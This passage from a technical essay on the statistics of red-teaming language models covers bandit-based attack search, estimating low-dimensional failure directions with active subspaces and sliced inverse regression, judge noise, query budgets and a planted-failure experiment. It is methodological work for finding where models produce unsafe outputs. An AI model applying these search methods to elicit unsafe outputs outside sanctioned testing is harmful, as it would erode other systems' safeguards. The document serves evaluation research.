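For Mistral 7B, the transferred bandit was almost as good as one trained on Mistral itself. For Llama 3 70B, it closed a little under half of the gap between random choice and a bandit trained on that model, but it achieved this higher rate from the first query. A red team would normally let the bandit keep learning, which should help most in cases like Llama 3 70B.

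The earlier models need to resemble the new one. When Huang and colleagues built their prior from different pairs of models, the worst pair gave an error up to 100 times that of the best. ProEval therefore groups models by their scores on other benchmarks and uses only those in the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. This grouping requires existing scores for the new model. During development, a team may have many versions of the same model from different training stages and settings, and Huang and colleagues suggest using these as a source of earlier results.

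A new benchmark has no earlier scores on the same questions, so the system has to rely on text embeddings. Using these, its estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks. Information can also carry over between kinds of input. After 15 tests, scores on a set of conversations reduced the error on a set of generated images from 11.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

It's less clear that a team can reuse a list of a model's weakest styles. Ziakas and colleagues propose diagnosing each model's weaknesses by the styles their bandit chooses most often. But for three of the four models they report, the two versions of the bandit favoured different styles. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, one version used a single style for 71 percent of its queries, while the other used that style for 10 percent. A bandit can settle on a style because that style happened to succeed early, so a team that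 wants to compare styles should test each one equally often on the same requests.

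## Testing for low dimension and calculating a budget

A team can test whether a model's failures depend on only a few directions in embedding space before relying on that assumption. The result applies only to one embedding, one distribution of prompts and one judge, so the team has to fix all three before testing. A straight line in one encoder's embedding may be a curve in another's, and a judge with a different definition of failure produces different scores. A property that hardly varies among the sampled prompts will seem irrelevant to failure, even if it varies a lot among users' prompts.

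The team then estimates the relevant directions, checks that they are stronger than chance would produce, and tests whether they predict failures on new prompts.

### Active subspaces

If the team can obtain gradients of the expected score, it can combine them in the matrix

C = average of ∇r(x)∇r(x)ᵀ over the chosen distribution of prompts.

CAB-LP's guarantee uses the same matrix, averaged over a sphere. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) shows that each eigenvalue of C equals the average squared slope of the score along its eigenvector. If the score depends on exactly k directions, at most k eigenvalues are above zero. In practice the rest will be small rather than zero, so the team looks for a sharp drop after the first few. The eigenvectors before the drop span the active subspace.

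Their example is the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Both coordinates affect it, so a method that ranks coordinates would count two relevant inputs. But the slopes along the two axes are always in the ratio 7:3, so C has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, recommend this procedure:

1. Decide how many eigenvalues to examine. To see a drop after the fifth, one needs at least six.
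2. Draw N points at random and compute the gradient at each, where N is the number of eigenvalues times ln d times a factor between 2 and 10. For six eigenvalues and d = 768, this is about 80 to 400 gradients.
3. Average the products ∇r(x)∇r(x)ᵀ and compute the eigenvalues.
4. Resample the N gradients with replacement at least 100 times and recompute the eigenvalues each time. Their spread shows how uncertain they are.
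5. Look for a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues that is clearly larger than this spread.

The error in the estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue gap. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, the first five may still add up to 90 percent of the total, but there is no clear gap after the fifth to justify stopping there.

A team that has only a pool of scored prompts can't take small steps from them to measure slopes. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (Breaz, Munoz Zuniga et al., 2026) instead fits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses the slopes of its predictions. It then rotates the coordinates to match the estimated directions, refits the model and re-estimates the directions, all without new queries. The method could reuse the scores from a system such as Bayesian red teaming, although prompts chosen by a search aren't a random sample. Errors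 in a poor first fit can also bias the later estimates.

### Sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression works directly on a random sample of scored prompts. Li (1991) introduced it in *Slicing Regression*, and Zhang and colleagues used it inside a search. *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2015) gives the full calculation. The team sorts the prompts by score and divides them into H equal slices. For each slice, let m be the slice's average embedding minus the overall average. The team averages the matrices mmᵀ over the slices, takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and multiplies these by the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix to correct for correlations between coordinates.

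With H slices, the method can find at most H − 1 directions, because the slice averages add up to zero. With one generation per prompt and a pass/fail judge, there are only two distinct scores, so the method can find only one direction, whatever k is. Five generations per prompt give six possible failure rates, which is just enough for k = 5 if all six occur often.

The method also needs many more prompts than the embedding has dimensions. Lin and colleagues prove that its estimate converges to the right directions only if d/n shrinks towards zero, where n is the number of prompts. If the scores are assigned at random, each eigenvalue averages about d/n, on a scale where 1 means that a direction fully separates the slices. With 5,000 prompts and d = 768, chance alone therefore produces an average of about 0.15.

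Even with enough prompts, the method often misses some of the directions when k is above 4. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023) explain in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* that this happens because, for link functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process, the weakest relevant direction's eigenvalue usually shrinks exponentially as k grows. They conclude that the number of samples needed typically grows at least as fast as e^(θk)·k·d, for some positive constant θ. A team that finds only three or four directions therefore can't conclude that there are no more.

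### Shuffled scores and held-out prompts

To estimate how large an eigenvalue chance can produce, the team shuffles the scores among the prompts and repeats the analysis, perhaps 200 times. It keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. If the pool contains groups of paraphrases, the team should shuffle whole groups, because paraphrases tend to have similar scores and shuffling them separately would underestimate the eigenvalues that chance can produce. If the team measures slopes by taking small steps from base points, it can shuffle the scores between each base point and its shifted copies.

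Next, the team learns k directions from one part of the prompts and tests them on the rest, keeping paraphrases on the same side of the split. It trains the same kind of predictor on each of these inputs:

- the positions along the k learned directions
- the full embedding
- the positions along k random directions
- the positions along the k directions in which the prompts vary most

The evidence favours a small k if the learned directions predict held-out failures about as well as the full embedding, and clearly better than random directions or the directions of greatest variance. Random directions are easy to beat, because when d is 768, the projection of a unit vector onto the span of five of them typically has a length of only 0.08. The directions of greatest variance are harder to beat, because they often separate prompts by topic.

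If a low-dimensional predictor only matches one trained on the full embedding, that is little evidence of low dimension when there was too little data to train a predictor on 768 numbers. Better predictions after rotating the coordinates aren't enough evidence either. Rotation improved Breaz and colleagues' predictions, but discarding the weaker directions brought no further significant gain, so they kept all d directions.

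A stricter check compares held-out prompts with nearly the same positions along the k directions. Their expected scores should be nearly equal. If the expected failure rate is 0.2 and each prompt has 25 generations, sampling noise gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 0.08. If the measured standard deviation is 0.2, something else affects the score, either another direction or a detail that the encoder discards. For k = 5, the team would need a very large pool to find enough prompts that match on all five positions.

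### When failures are rare

Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function varies only in a small part of the space, randomly sampled gradients may miss the true directions. Suppose 0.8 percent of prompts fail, as for BlenderBot-3B, and the score is flat everywhere else. The chance that 20 random base points all miss the failure region is 0.992²⁰, or 85 percent. If they all miss, every measured slope is zero apart from noise, and the model appears to have no relevant directions.

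Sliced inverse regression has a similar problem. Suppose the 768-dimensional embedding has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and prompts fail when they are more than 2.4 standard deviations above the mean along one direction. The failing prompts average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean along that direction. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains about eight failures, so the random error in their average embedding has a squared length of 768/8 = 96, compared with 7.5 for the real shift. The estimated direction has a correlation of only 0.27 with the true one. With 10,000 prompts and 80 failures, the correlation rises to 0.66.

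These figures apply when one slice contains all the failures and no safe prompts. If the team cuts the 10,000 prompts into ten equal slices, the slice with the 80 failures also contains 920 safe prompts, and the correlation falls to about 0.2.

Engineers who study rare breakdowns have a partial remedy. In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) replace the yes-or-no failure indicator with a smooth function that is also above zero for near-failures. They start with a very gradual function, estimate the relevant directions and move the sampling along them towards failures, then repeat these steps with steeper functions. Breaz and colleagues, who build on this method, show that gradients near the failure boundary matter most in the later stages.

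The remedy needs a score, such as a beam's remaining strength, that is graded even for safe cases. If the judge gives no such score, the team could sample around known failures, but the test would then cover only those failure modes.

### Correlated features and false directions

Suppose that formality causes failures and length does not, but the two have a correlation of 0.6 among the sampled prompts. If the failing prompts are one standard deviation more formal than average, they will also be about 0.6 standard deviations longer. The difference in averages is then (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the formality direction. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix gives (1, 0), the formality direction, so sliced inverse regression corrects this error when the covariance is known.

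The correction fails if the encoder records length but not formality, because it then attributes formality's effect to length. It also becomes unstable if the embeddings hardly vary in some directions, because the inverse covariance then has very large entries.

Curved relationships are harder to correct. Suppose that the score depends only on x₁, and that x₂ equals x₁² − 1 for every prompt. If x₁ has a standard normal distribution, the two coordinates have zero correlation, so the covariance matrix does not reveal the relationship. But the slice averages trace a curve in two dimensions, so the method finds a second direction. Li's method excludes such cases by assuming a linearity condition, which requires the average of any other feature to be a linear function of the positions along the relevant directions. Zhu, Miao and Peng (2006) note that the condition can fail in small or moderate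 dimensions but tends to hold approximately when d is large. Embeddings that form tight clusters by topic could still violate it.

Held-out prompts from the same source don't expose these errors, because they contain the same correlations. The team can instead rewrite prompts to change one property while keeping the others fixed. If making a formal prompt longer doesn't change its failure rate, length isn't causing the failures.

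### Generation and judge noise

If a prompt fails with probability p, its measured failure rate after N generations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For a prompt that fails half the time (p = 0.5), it takes 25 generations to bring the standard error of the estimated failure rate down to 0.1. Rare failures need more generations to detect, since a prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of passing five in a row.

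Further results from Broadwater and Broadwater's September 2026 study show how much this matters.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 generations per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 generations per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 generations | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 generations | 1,554 | 290 |

Five generations were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but for Qwen they missed about half of the prompts that failed in the longer run, and for Gemma more than two-thirds. Labeling those prompts as safe leaves less signal for learning directions.

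The judge adds its own errors. It agreed with a human on 80 percent of 200 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.598, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human confirmed 81.1 percent of the failures the judge reported, and the judge identified 76.0 percent of the failures the human found.

If about a fifth of the reported failures in the full run are also false, more generations would not average out most of the false alarms. Only 290 of the 5,694 prompts had any reported failures in Gemma's 150 generations. If false alarms were equally likely on every prompt, they could account for at most about 0.035 percent of responses, or 6 percent of the reported failures. Any false alarms beyond that must be concentrated on particular prompts. A judge that repeatedly mislabels one kind of answer could therefore produce a stable direction that also predicts held-out scores. To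 detect this, the team needs labels from humans or a different judge for responses to prompts at both ends of each direction.

### A worked budget

Suppose d = 768, k = 5, and the tester can test any point of the space. Testing 20 base points, plus one step along each axis from each of them, takes 20 × 769 = 15,380 points, or 384,500 queries at 25 generations per point. A map with five intervals per direction has 5⁵ = 3,125 cells, which take another 78,125 queries to test. The total is 462,625 queries, and the judge has to score as many answers.

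This may still be too few to find the directions. Suppose that the score has a slope of 2 along one of the relevant directions at each base point, and that the steps have length 0.25. The squared changes in score over the 768 steps then add up to (2 × 0.25)² = 0.25. With failure rates near one half, each measured rate has an error of about 0.1, and the squared errors add up to 7.68. If four base points reveal each direction, averaging them reduces this to 1.92. The estimated direction then has a correlation of about

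√(0.25 / (0.25 + 1.92)) = 0.34

with the true one, even if the tester knows which base points to average. Raising the correlation to 0.9 takes about 33 times as many repeats, or 12.6 million queries.

With one-sided steps, the tester also subtracts the same base score from all 768 shifted scores, so an error in the base score moves every estimated slope by the same amount. This can create a strong false direction whose entries are all equal. The tester can remove it by subtracting the average of the 768 slopes from each slope, which loses only the information along that direction.

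The next table applies the same design to other cases. The last column assumes that the base points divide equally among the relevant directions.

| Case | Queries to find directions | Queries to test cells | Total | Correlation with each true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 768, k = 5 | 384,500 | 78,125 | 462,625 | 0.34 |
| d = 768, k = 2 | 384,500 | 625 | 385,125 | 0.50 |
| Reduced to 50 dimensions, k = 5 | 25,500 | 78,125 | 103,625 | 0.82 |
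| Reduced to 50 dimensions, k = 2 | 25,500 | 625 | 26,125 | 0.91 |
| Directions known, k = 5 | 0 | 78,125 | 78,125 | 1 |
| Directions known, k = 2 | 0 | 625 | 625 | 1 |

Reducing the embedding to 50 dimensions helps a great deal, but only if it keeps the relevant directions. For k = 2, finding the directions takes nearly all the queries, so knowing them in advance saves almost the whole budget. For k = 5 in 50 dimensions, testing the cells takes most of the queries.

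These designs are illustrative, and their totals are not lower bounds. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (2015), for example, estimates the subspace with fewer measurements per point than there are coordinates. A search may also need only some of the cells. But 20 base points is well below the 80 to 400 gradients that Constantine and Gleich's rule gives, and estimating that many with one-sided steps and 25 repeats would take 1.5 to 7.7 million queries. Constantine and Gleich recommend such steps only when the function is not too noisy and does not take too much computation to evaluate.

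A team that wants only one failure should usually try random sampling first. If prompts are spread evenly over the 3,125 cells and every prompt in one cell fails, random sampling would find about 123 failures in the 384,500 queries that the stepping design uses to look for directions. Learning the directions makes more sense if the team wants a map of the failures or can reuse the directions on later versions of the model. With k = 2, mapping each later version would take 625 queries, as long as the directions haven't changed.

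### A planted-failure experiment

Researchers can most easily measure whether a search benefits from a small k by testing it on failures whose k they have chosen. Zhang and colleagues did part of this by testing their search on two artificial functions at different ambient dimensions. An experiment for red-teaming would use embeddings of real prompts and vary d and k separately.

The researcher reduces the embeddings of a million prompts to 50 dimensions, picks k random directions within them, and defines a failure region that depends only on a prompt's position along those directions. To raise the total number of dimensions, d, above 50, the researcher restores some of the discarded dimensions, which don't affect the score, then rescales and rotates the space so that the order of the coordinates doesn't show which directions matter. One series of tests keeps k at 2 and raises d from 50 to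 768, and another keeps d at 768 and raises k from 1 to 10.

The failure region must contain the same share of prompts every time, say 0.1 percent. Otherwise a larger k could make failures rarer, and the researcher couldn't separate the effect of k from the effect of rarity. To measure coverage, the researcher divides each failure region into 25 equally likely parts. Random search needs 1,000 queries on average to find the first failure and about 38,300 to find 20 of the 25 parts, regardless of d and k.

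For each search method, the researcher plots the median number of queries needed to reach the first failure and 20 parts, including burn-in queries. If the method exploits the few relevant directions, its curve should rise much more slowly with d than the curve of a full-space method. Its advantage over random search should also disappear as k grows. A useful control is a failure region of the same size that depends on all d dimensions, such as a ball around one prompt. A method that does equally well on this control is probably relying on similarity between neighbouring prompts.

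The researcher should repeat the experiment with a score that rises gradually towards the failure region and with one that is flat outside it, because the theory predicts that the two need very different numbers of queries. Random pass/fail outcomes and a judge with known error rates would make the test more realistic. The researcher could also fine-tune an open model to fail on the planted region, then check how closely its actual failures follow the rule. Success on planted failures would show that a method can use low-dimensional structure when it exists, but the researcher would still need the held-out test to find out whether a deployed model's own failures have that structure.
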